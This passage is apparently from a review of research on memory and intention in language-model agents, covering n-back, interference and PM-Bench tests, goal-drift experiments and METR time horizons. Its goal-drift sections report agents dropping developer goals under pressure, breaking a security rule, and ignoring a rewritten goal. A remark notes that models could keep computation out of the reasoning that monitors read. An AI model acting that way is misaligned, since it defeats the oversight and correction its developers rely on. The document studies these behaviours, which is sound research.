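| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 14B compared each letter with the one just before it, regardless of the instructions. Hu and Lewis then gave the model up to ten short practice sequences with corrections, as an experimenter might do with a person, but it never got two consecutive sequences right. If a person responded this way, an observer would conclude that they were doing the wrong task and would learn nothing about their memory.

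GPT-3.5 was in the middle group, though, and misunderstanding doesn't fully explain its results. Hu and Lewis studied Gemma 2 27B to represent that group. It started the 2-back test correctly but drifted towards 1-back answers, which became more common about halfway through. When the researchers filled its earlier replies with 1-back answers, it became more likely to continue that way, so it seems to have copied its own mistakes.

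Drifting away from the instructions could count as a failure of working memory, since psychologists usually include keeping a goal active among the functions of its executive component. Hu and Lewis say only that problems with understanding the task and keeping to it explain the poor scores "at least in part". But they still undermine the claim that GPT-3.5 could hold about three letters, because limited capacity would not explain why the model switched to a different rule.

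Hu and Lewis also gave Llama 3.1 70B harder versions of the n-back task. At 10-back it named the correct letter 57% of the time, or 72% if it first saw worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back. Having models recite the last n letters before each answer helped even the weakest ones. A person wouldn't have time to do this, so Hu and Lewis reported those results only for comparison.

### High spans and weak control

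In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a wider set of tests to six open models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. They varied the prompts, because a model's score can depend heavily on the wording, and compared the results with published human norms.

| Test | Accuracy of the six models | People (approximate) |
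|---|---|---|
| 50 digits forward | 99–100% | 0% |
| 15 digits backward | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting | 12–32% | 77% |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | about 40–60% | 93–96% |

The models met or beat the human norms on every span test, but not on the last two tests, which measure other executive functions. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. The experimenter says only whether each choice was right, and changes the rule without warning. Most of the models scored about the same as they would have by picking one of the three rules at random each time. More explicit instructions, including a strategy, raised the best score to 52%.

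In the flanker test, the models had to respond to the middle letter of strings such as B B C B B. Psychologists mainly measure how much the conflicting letters on either side slow people down. Models have no comparable reaction time, so de Langis and colleagues compared accuracy, which is usually high in people.

A version of Llama 3.1 8B that reasons in writing before it answers scored 91% on the flanker test, compared with 47% for the version without reasoning. It used several hundred tokens to work out which letter was in the middle. Reasoning helped less with card sorting, where some models were still reasoning when they reached a limit of 30,000 tokens.

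The language models tested by De Langis and colleagues repeated 50 digits forward with nearly perfect accuracy, but they were much less accurate with 15 digits backward, and their n-back scores were no better than human scores. They were therefore weaker at manipulating and updating information than at repeating it. Because working memory includes manipulating and updating, De Langis and colleagues oversimplify when they conclude that the bottleneck is other executive functions and not working memory.

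The n-back scores also depend on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76% on 1-back here, but when Hu and Lewis gave it a worked example, it named the correct letter every time. The model can evidently do the task, so the 76% probably measures how well it followed the prompts.

### Rereading and remembering

A language model that repeats 50 digits in a digit span test still has all 50 in its context window, whereas a person taking the test can't hear the digits again. The model's task is closer to copying digits from a card, which doesn't test a person's memory. A 2025 version of *Strong Memory, Weak Control* acknowledges that the comparison with people is "inherently flawed in the case of memory".

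Showing the items one at a time, as in n-back, doesn't solve the problem, because the earlier letters stay in the conversation and the model has to find the right one. Hu and Lewis could sometimes see this in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In Qwen 2 72B, the head most focused on the correct earlier letter gave it an average of 72% of its attention during one 2-back sequence. In Llama 3.1 70B, which scored higher, no head gave it more than 9%, so the two models may find the letter in different ways.

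The difference between rereading and remembering matters for people too. *Beyond Completion* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same chains of arithmetic became much harder for adults when they had to recall the numbers from a memorised list instead of reading them on a screen.

An evaluator can't just take the card away by deleting the digits from the context window, because the test would then measure the model's notes or summaries. That is a reasonable thing to measure in an agent, but it is a different ability. (Stored memory across sessions is a separate subject.)

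Rereading doesn't make every task easy. Most of the models got many lists wrong in the backward digit task, even though all the digits were visible. A model may have trouble picking out the right item among similar ones, or combining several items into a result that the text doesn't contain. Some newer tests focus on these difficulties, while others ask about information that never appeared in the text.

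### Values that keep changing

In psychology, proactive interference means that old information makes newer information harder to recall. People with greater working memory capacity tend to resist it better. Wang and Sun (2025) turned this into a test for language models in *Unable to Forget*. The model reads a stream of updates such as "tools: plunger; landform: valley; tools: hammer; landform: dune" and must then give the latest word in each category, here "hammer" and "dune". The calendar agent has the same problem if a meeting has moved four times and somebody asks when it is.

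The main experiment had 46 categories, and each received between 3 and 400 updates in mixed order. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates)

Here a and b are constants for each model. Each doubling of the number of updates therefore lowered accuracy by about the same amount, whether from 4 to 8 or from 200 to 400. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. With 400 updates, the group of largest models still had fairly high accuracy, but all but one of the models in the next group scored zero. At first, the wrong answers were mostly recent words from the same category. As the updates increased, the models gave much older words, and eventually words that had never appeared.

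A longer context window didn't seem to improve performance when Wang and Sun compared 30 open models. They scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve. Model size predicted this score (p = 0.005) but context window length did not (p = 0.89), though the two together explained only 26% of the variation. This is evidence against using "working memory" as another name for the context window, as Anthropic's guide does, because a model may accept a very long text and still lose track of which information in it is current.

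More updates also make the text longer, which could have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% with two categories and under 5% with all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that models have a limited capacity to resist interference, and that all the categories share this capacity.

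The experiment shows that length isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish what else is involved. The model did well when it reported two categories, even though each category had just as many outdated words as when it reported 46. The difference was the number of answers it had to find and write. A limit on how many things a model can look up for one reply would explain the result equally well. Asking about the 46 categories in 46 separate requests, with the same stream each time, would help distinguish these explanations.

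How accuracy declined also depended on the order of the updates. When they came in a strict sequence instead of a random mixture, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped abruptly to nearly zero. A single "capacity" number for a model would not show this difference.

Telling the models to forget the earlier words, or marking them as outdated, helped only slightly, although people can use such instructions. According to Wang and Sun, people's accuracy also tends to level off as interference grows, because they can detach old associations before learning new ones. The comparison of model sizes excluded reasoning models, most of which were too slow to finish the tests, so it doesn't show how much written reasoning would have helped.

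### Keeping a secret number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (originally titled "Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory"), Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that n-back tests do not distinguish keeping something in mind from retrieving it from the context window. In their view, a fair test has to use something the model never wrote or read, so they kept the information to be remembered out of the text.

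In Huang and colleagues' number guessing game, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and a fixed reply confirms that it has. The user then asks whether the number is, say, 4. The researchers asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always in a new conversation, and added up the rates at which the model answered "yes" for each number.

If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, the total should be 1. Suppose it chooses 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. It will then say yes to "Is it 7?" 60% of the time, yes to "Is it 3?" 40% of the time, and no to everything else. The rates add up to 1 however strongly it prefers certain numbers:

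P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05 because they answered no to almost every guess. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a total of 0.64. Three models had totals close to 1, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085. That result, for the range 1 to 10, was probably a coincidence, since the same model's total was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. When models answered yes, it was usually to 7, which is also a favourite number among people.

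The test can give evidence that a model hasn't stored a number, but a total of 1 doesn't prove that it has. A model that made no choice beforehand would also get 1 if it always said yes to 7 and no to the rest.

The second game asks the model to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. Huang and colleagues stopped a game when no object on their list of 60 fit all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

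Huang and colleagues attribute these contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object, but one of their controls suggests otherwise. At every step, they told GPT-4o which object it had supposedly chosen, and they gave it the correct ranking of the objects by weight, length and so on. Its success rate was still only 27.5%, so most of its failures in this control must have come from something other than the lack of a stored object, such as misreading the rankings or making bad comparisons.

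The third test is based on a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, duplicates the list, and follows instructions to move numbers around, set one aside and discard others. If it makes no mistakes, the last remaining number matches the one it set aside. Without written reasoning, the models that attempted the trick succeeded in 0% to 26% of 150 trials. Reasoning models did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 100% of trials, o3-mini in 97% and o4-mini in 36%. Some successes may be luck, because a model that answers 7 to both final questions also passes. About two-thirds of o4-mini's correct answers involved a 7.

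A model that fails the guessing game lacks a way to commit to something without writing it down. Such a commitment is possible in principle, since a model's internal activations at one point in the text can influence what it writes later. But the models Huang and colleagues tested seem to rarely commit to a number when asked to think of one, and instead work out a plausible answer to each question as it comes.

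This needn't stop a model from reasoning well. In the magic trick, the reasoning models could write down the four numbers and update the list. Huang and colleagues call this an "architectural bypass" and compare it to using a calculator, since schools still test arithmetic even though calculators exist. The comparison is fair when testing what a model can do internally, but an office agent can also write things down.

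The written note must still be available when the agent needs it, and harnesses sometimes discard earlier reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the lack of unwritten commitments also explains why agents drift from their goals, but didn't test any agents.

### Running totals without written steps

Hou and colleagues test something closer to ordinary work, which is keeping a running total. In the November 2026 version of their paper, each problem gives three people a starting number of points, followed by three, five or seven updates in which they gain, lose or transfer points. The model has to give one person's final score. In one problem, Leo starts with 15 points, and the updates that affect him add 2, take away 2 and take away 3:

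15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12

His score goes from 15 to 17, back to 15, and then to 12. None of the intermediate scores appears in the text, so a model can't find the answer just by rereading. (This problem has a shortcut, however. The first two updates cancel out, so a model that applied only the last one to the starting score would also get 12.)

The researchers tested 18 models, from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models got 84.9% of single-step arithmetic problems right, but only 31.7% of the running totals when they had to answer without written steps. When the prompt asked them to write out the steps, they got 88.0% of the same totals right, and 12 of the 18 models made no mistakes.

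Running totals seem to be hard because the model has to combine the updates. The models got about 90% right on another set of problems, in which each update replaced the old value, for example by moving an object to a new room. There, the model only has to find the latest update, which contains the answer.

Falcon3-10B shows the effect of adding steps particularly clearly. Hou and colleagues asked it for the score after the first, second or third update of the same sequence, with 20 questions for each. The model got 18, 16 and 8 right, respectively, and none of its answers reached the length limit.

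For some other models, the length limit was the main problem. The basic test limited answers to 16 tokens, and a program accepted an answer only if it contained exactly one whole number and that number was correct. The researchers then gave the models the same 60 problems under other conditions.

| Model | Basic test (16 tokens) | Same prompt, 512 tokens | New instructions, 16 tokens | Written steps, 512 tokens |
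|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 65% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 58% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 8% | 17% | 32% |
| All 18 models | 31.7% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 88.0% |

In the two columns with 512 tokens, the program marked the last whole number in the answer and ignored any others.

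Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the basic test because the token limit cut off all 60 of its answers. With 512 tokens, it got every problem right if the marking program accepted answers containing more than one number. It still scored zero if the program required exactly one number, presumably because its answers showed the working. It also scored zero in a control that only required it to read values from the text, so its zero on the running totals is not evidence of poor tracking.

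Sonnet had room to write out its steps when it scored 100%, so that score doesn't show how well it can track a total silently. A separate set of 30 simpler problems, again with a limit of 16 tokens, gives a better clue. Sonnet scored zero with the original wording, but a more casual wording led it to give short answers, and it got 27 right and hit the limit on the other three. In seven of the 30, however, no update affected the person in question.

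The limit accounts for only part of the low average. It cut off 217 of the 1,080 answers on the basic test, and even if all of those had been right, the score would have been at most 52%. The small models often gave complete answers that were wrong.

Individual scores are also imprecise, since GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy varied by 40 percentage points across four randomly generated sets of 15 problems. The written-steps condition changes the instructions, the length limit and the marking rule, so the rise from 31.7% to 88.0% isn't due only to writing out the steps. The gain is 37 points over the 512-token condition, which uses the same length limit and marking rule.

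Hou and colleagues have also changed what they say the test measures. An earlier version, which covered 20 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, called it "Working Memory Fidelity-Active Manipulation" and said that human span tests had inspired it. The latest version calls it WMIP and doesn't claim that it is equivalent to those tests. All the updates remain visible, so a correct answer can't show whether the model kept a running total as it read or added everything up when it reached the question. (Both versions also examine whether the scores predict how well models do as agents, which is a separate question.)

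Evaluators can use the test to report that a model makes more mistakes as the number of updates grows, under a stated prompt and length limit. The evidence gives less support for calling the score a working memory capacity, which would imply a fixed limit, because Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 23% to 87% with new instructions.

People who monitor models by reading their reasoning need to know what a model can work out without written steps, because it could leave that work out of the reasoning they read. For them, the best model's score matters more than the average across all 18. GPT-5.2 got 93% of the running totals right in the basic test, although Hou and colleagues point out that a one-number answer doesn't rule out hidden computation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, and newer models may be able to follow longer sequences silently. The problems stop at seven updates,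 too few to find even GPT-5.2's limit.

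## Tests of carrying out an intention later

A model repeats digits or adds up scores when someone asks it to, but the calendar agent had to give its Thursday reminder without anyone asking for it that day. Tests of carrying out an intention later can measure any of four abilities, and an agent may have one without the others.

| Ability | Test with the calendar agent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling an instruction when asked | On Thursday morning, copy the agent's whole state and ask the copy what it has to send, and when | The copy names the reminder and the day |
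| Acting unprompted at the right moment | Say nothing more about the reminder after Monday | The reminder goes out on Thursday and on no other day |
| Keeping a goal under competing pressure | On Wednesday, have colleagues complain about reminders without cancelling this one | The reminder goes out as often as in runs without complaints |
| Updating when the user's mind changes | On Wednesday, have the manager move the reminder to Friday | The reminder goes out on Friday only, and the agent still follows its other instructions |

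The recall test needs a copy because the question would itself remind the agent.

### PM-Bench

The most detailed test of acting unprompted is Virtual Week, a board game that the psychologists Peter Rendell and Fergus Craik developed to study how ageing affects prospective memory. Each circuit of the board represents a day, and players must carry out errands at the right moments while going about everyday activities. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) turns the game into a text version for agents.

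The game has 80 steps spread over seven simulated days. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ongoing activities, such as pouring coffee or toasting bread. It can also choose from a menu that mixes its real tasks with lures. Of the 83 tasks, 57 depend on an event ("Book the appointment when a slot opens in the portal") and 26 on a time ("Take asthma medication at 21:00"). Seven of the tasks carry over from one day to a later one, and eleven updates cancel, replace or reschedule a task. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other information channels unless it checks them, and 15 tasks depend on a channel other than the clock.

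Liu and Gabriel's score, Set-F1, counts the due tasks that the agent does (hits), the due tasks that it doesn't do (misses) and the actions it takes that aren't due (false actions):

Set-F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false actions + misses)

If three tasks are due and the agent does two of them, it scores 4/5, or 80%. If it does one of them and also something that isn't due, it scores 2/5, or 40%. An agent therefore can't get a good score by doing everything on the menu or by doing nothing.

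In July 2026, Liu and Gabriel reported results for eight models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3. Each model ran in eight configurations. In the first, it had no help. In the second, it kept a to-do list of up to five items. The next three used a "heartbeat", a periodic reminder to check the channels. Either the agent could switch it on or the harness ran it automatically. In the sixth, three helper agents suggested checks and actions to a coordinator. The last two reused the runs from the sixth but let the helpers vote on the actions.

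| Configuration | Average Set-F1 | GPT-5.4 | False actions per week | Checks per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.0% | 72.5% | 25 | 13 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 73.5% | 17 | 15 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 79.1% | 22 | 16 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 63.8% | 53 | 22 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 74.1% | 61 | 25 |
| Helpers and coordinator | 45.2% | 56.5% | 34 | 208 |
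| Helpers, majority vote | 37.2% | 38.9% | 82 | 208 |
| Helpers, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 49.2% | 35 | 208 |

GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, the best result of any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help. The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but the detailed results show that 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat.

The optional heartbeat's lead is also fragile. Most of it comes from Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%, well above the two larger Qwen models. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list would have the highest average, at about 65% against 64%. Every model played the same week, so a few lucky choices could change the ranking.

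Liu and Gabriel didn't give the test to people, and so the scores don't show whether these agents are more forgetful than a person.

### Memory or monitoring?

An agent may score low on PM-Bench without having forgotten anything. The menu shows the text of pending tasks at every step, and sometimes the cue as well, as in "Take antibiotic at breakfast." It also includes lures, so the agent still has to work out which actions it has promised and whether they are due, but it doesn't have to recall them without a reminder. The original instructions may also remain readable. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) describes the plain configuration as reasoning from the ongoing dialogue, with no separate store.

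The ongoing activity is also much less demanding than a prospective-memory test for people requires, because any of the three choices is acceptable. The prompt also describes the task as a prospective memory evaluation. An agent that sees a menu of possible errands at every step is closer to a person watching for the moment to act.

Many of the failures seem to occur because agents don't check the clock or another channel. Agents without help made about 13 checks in the whole week, fewer than the number of tasks that depended only on the time. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library channel, and the visible scene gave no sign that the task was due. With the optional heartbeat, agents completed 54.7% of tasks that required checking the clock but 10.0% of those that required checking another channel.

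More checking didn't solve the problem. The configuration with helpers made 208 checks a week but completed only 5.0% of the tasks that depended on a channel other than the clock. Its agents also did worse on tasks whose cue was in plain view. They evidently had trouble deciding what to do with the information, and perhaps knowing which channel to check.

Two changes to the test, made separately and then together, would distinguish these problems. The harness could show every channel's current reading at each step, so that the agent never has to check. It could also restate all outstanding instructions, including any updates, just before each choice. Better performance with the first change would point to a problem with monitoring, and better performance with the second would point to a problem with memory. Errors that remained with both changes would come from misjudging whether a cue matched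 an instruction.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already includes a control of this sort for conversations. In a typical item, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says that they have arrived. The model should mention the cello. In the matched version, the same conversation ends with a direct question about where the cello is. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The model still had access to the information, so losing it can't explain the fall.

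The users in these conversations never asked for a reminder, though, so a model may have stayed silent because it had no instruction to give one. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request for reminders, GPT-4.1's score on items about keeping track of objects and states rose from 57% to 100%, and from 32% to 81% when the conversation was 40,000 tokens long. The missing request therefore explains much of the apparent forgetting, but some of it remained in long conversations.

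The test also included conversations in which the user had already dealt with the problem. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave 98% of the reminders needed in the basic version, but handled only 44% of the resolved cases correctly because it often still reminded the user.

### Reminders and memory tools

Repeating an instruction that is still in the context window should help an agent only if it doesn't read everything equally well. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this with formatting rules, such as ending an answer with an exact phrase. Three models followed 86–89% of the rules when given only the original request, and 67–72% when the prompt also included five arithmetic problems. They followed 93–100% when the rule was under a prominent heading and the prompt ended with a reminder.

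The reminder probably explains only part of the improvement. The prompts that included a reminder omitted the original writing task, so the models had less to do. Misunderstanding may also account for some of the losses. A model told to end its essay with a phrase, and then given an arithmetic problem, might put the phrase at the end of the essay and the arithmetic after it. The checking program would count that as a failure, although the model had remembered the rule. Rules about how to end an answer were in fact among those with the largest losses, while bans on certain words had almost none.

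Memory tools have had mixed results on PM-Bench. Most of them save notes and later retrieve the ones that resemble the current text, which works poorly for noticing that a task is due at a certain time. In September 2026, Zhao and Wu reported that DeepSeek-Chat scored 67.7% with no tool and between 46.5% and 58.3% with tools of this kind, depending on which of six it used. Their own system stores each intention as a record with a trigger, an action and a status. Ordinary code compares times and removes finished tasks, and the model handles the language. With this system, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% and missed none of the tasks that carried over from an earlier day.

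Zhao and Wu compare their result with the 65.1% in the original paper, an average over eight other models. Comparing it with DeepSeek-Chat's own 67.7% is fairer and gives a gain of 15 points. Their system also prompts the agent to check the channels that its stored tasks depend on, so the gain doesn't settle the question about memory and monitoring.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which keeps a list of intentions and decides in a separate step whether the present situation calls for any of them. In November 2026, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52.2% to 76.0% and cut false actions by more than half. Ordinary retrieval raised the model's score to 66.2%, although it had made DeepSeek-Chat perform worse.

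### Goal drift

An agent can remember an instruction but stop following it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and measure it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, gives the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The agent buys and sells shares over several trading quarters. News articles describe rivals that are making more money, and stakeholders email to complain about poor returns. No message directly tells the agent to change its goal. If the agent gives in to this pressure, it starts to receive articles that praise its new direction.

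The main score compares the share of the available budget that the agent puts into companies that suit its goal, with and without the pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable companies without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2. If the percentage is higher under pressure, drift counts as zero. A separate score covers inaction, the agent's failure to sell unsuitable shares it already owns.

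The four models, all from 2024, drifted a lot when the prompt just stated the goal, scoring 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. They drifted much less when the prompt also said that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other consideration completely. This suggests another explanation for the high scores, which is that an agent told only to maximise profits may reasonably conclude that its employer wants something more complicated when the fund's own stakeholders say they care about pollution.

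In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 such runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They suspect that models copy the pattern of their earlier actions. To test this, they replaced those actions with random strings, and drift increased with the number of strings. They call this evidence only suggestive. It is further weakened because an agent that starts writing random strings can't trade, and this counts as maximum drift even though the agent hasn't adopted another goal.

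Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from a lapse:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable holdings − unsuitable holdings) / total budget

A fund entirely in suitable shares scores 0, and one entirely in unsuitable shares scores 1. Under pressure from news and emails, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. But when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, along with the record of its drift, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others identified the goal and put new money into suitable shares, but kept the shares they had taken over. The effect was much weaker in a second simulation, about prioritising patients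 in an emergency room, so it may depend on the task.

For an office agent that takes over a half-finished job from a colleague's cheaper agent, this matters more than the original result.

Coding agents drift in a way that looks even less like forgetting. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a rule in the system prompt and then 12 programming requests in a row. Comments in the code argued against the rule. A program searched the finished code for text that showed whether the agent had complied. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security over speed, the agents mostly kept to it. If they were just forgetting the rule, it shouldn't matter so much which value it favoured. Better memory wouldn't prevent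 this drift, which some developers might want to keep.

### When the user's requirements change

Zero drift can also mean that an agent would keep pursuing its goal even if told to change it. In one test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to change the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. The same behaviour would have earned them a perfect score if the goal had stayed the same. Evaluators therefore need to test both whether an agent keeps its goal and whether it can change that goal when instructed.

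*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle a user's changes of mind during travel planning. A simulated user asks for a trip to two or three Chinese cities and revises the request over up to 15 turns. The agent has 18 tools for finding options such as trains and hotels, and the longest cases involve more than 150 tool calls. In one hard set, the user asks for something impossible and later withdraws it. In another, the user switches between two similar itineraries and may ask the agent to merge them.

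The strict score requires a plan with no errors. The loose score requires a feasible plan but allows one unmet user requirement and up to two other planning faults, such as a badly ordered route. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did best in February 2026.

| Tasks | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 49% |
| Medium | 55% | 13% |
| Hard: many small changes | 44% | 14% |
| Hard: impossible requests, later withdrawn | 18% | 0% |
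| Hard: ambiguous wishes | 20% | 0% |
| Hard: switching and merging plans | 36% | 10% |
| All | 45.0% | 18.5% |

These scores don't directly measure updating, because a plan can also fail for other reasons, such as a museum's opening hours. As a control, Shen and colleagues gave the agent the requirements in a single message. On the two hardest sets, loose scores were more than 20 points lower over many turns than with a single message. That gap is better evidence of trouble with changing requirements than the low scores are. But for narrow requirements, such as a hotel's cancellation policy, agents did better over several turns, since they could correct mistakes as they went.

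Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, score updating more directly. After each of 570 user messages, a program works out which requirements now apply:

current requirements = (previous requirements + new ones) − withdrawn ones

It then gives one score for meeting the new requirements and another for preserving the old ones that still apply. Of 18 models tested in June 2026, Gemma 4 31B was best at meeting new requirements and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at preserving old ones. A single score for following the user would have hidden this difference. An agent that rebuilds the whole trip around the latest message could do well on the first score and badly on the second.

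### What "intention" means in these tests

None of these experiments requires an agent to want anything. Arike and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that treating a complex system as if it had goals can be a good way to predict its behaviour, and make no claims about what happens inside the model. Mittal likewise calls the behaviour a "functional analog" of prospective memory.

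In this sense, an agent intends to send the reminder on Thursday if Monday's instruction reliably governs what it does later. An evaluator can check four things:

- After the instruction, the agent usually sends the reminder on Thursday.
- Without the instruction, it rarely sends one.
- After the instruction, it rarely sends the reminder on another day.
- If the manager cancels the instruction, it rarely sends the reminder at all.

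An agent that reminds everybody about everything would pass the first check and fail the others. An agent should also pass the checks when the wording and errands change, since otherwise it may only have a habit of responding to one detail, such as the mention of Thursday.

Some philosophers ask for more than this. Michael Bratman describes an intention as a commitment that shapes the rest of a person's planning. Somebody who intends to send a message on Thursday will find out the addresses beforehand, avoid plans that would get in the way, and not reconsider without a reason. Evaluators could test much of this behaviour too. For example, they could announce on Wednesday that the messaging system will be down the next day, and see whether the agent arranges another way to reach people. PM-Bench scores only whether the agent takes the action at the right step.

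Others would want evidence that a state inside the model represents the goal and causes the action, and researchers have started to look for such states with probes. On this view, where the intention is stored matters a great deal. Gemma-E2B, a small model that can run on a phone-sized device, scored 4.2% on PM-Bench without help and 66.2% with Zhao and Wu's store of typed records. By the four checks, the combined system has many of the intentions that the model lacked. Someone who requires the intention to be inside the model would attribute the improvement to the harness.

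## Success rates on long tasks

Tests like PlanBench and PM-Bench are meant to isolate one ability. Most public claims about long-running agents are based on a less specific test, in which an evaluator gives the agent a job that would take a person hours or days and records whether the agent finishes it. A long job presumably takes both planning and memory, but an agent can also fail for other reasons, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that either ability is weak. A few recent experiments have begun to separate the causes of failure.

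### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in March 2025. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs rather than the agent's working time, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks the agent completes.

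METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the runs, and reviewers look for any in which the agent cheated.
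3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. METR estimates α and β separately for each agent. A higher α means more success at every length, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

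Suppose an agent has α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, with time in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For a 32-minute task, the log-odds of success are 4.9 − 0.7 × 5 = 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of success. For a 512-minute task they are −1.4, which gives 20%. Somebody who needs the agent to succeed four times in five can therefore only give it tasks of up to about half an hour, even though its horizon is over two hours.

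### The newest estimates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses a suite of 228 tasks. The table shows three of its estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
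| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed a 14.5-hour estimate for this model to about eight or 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

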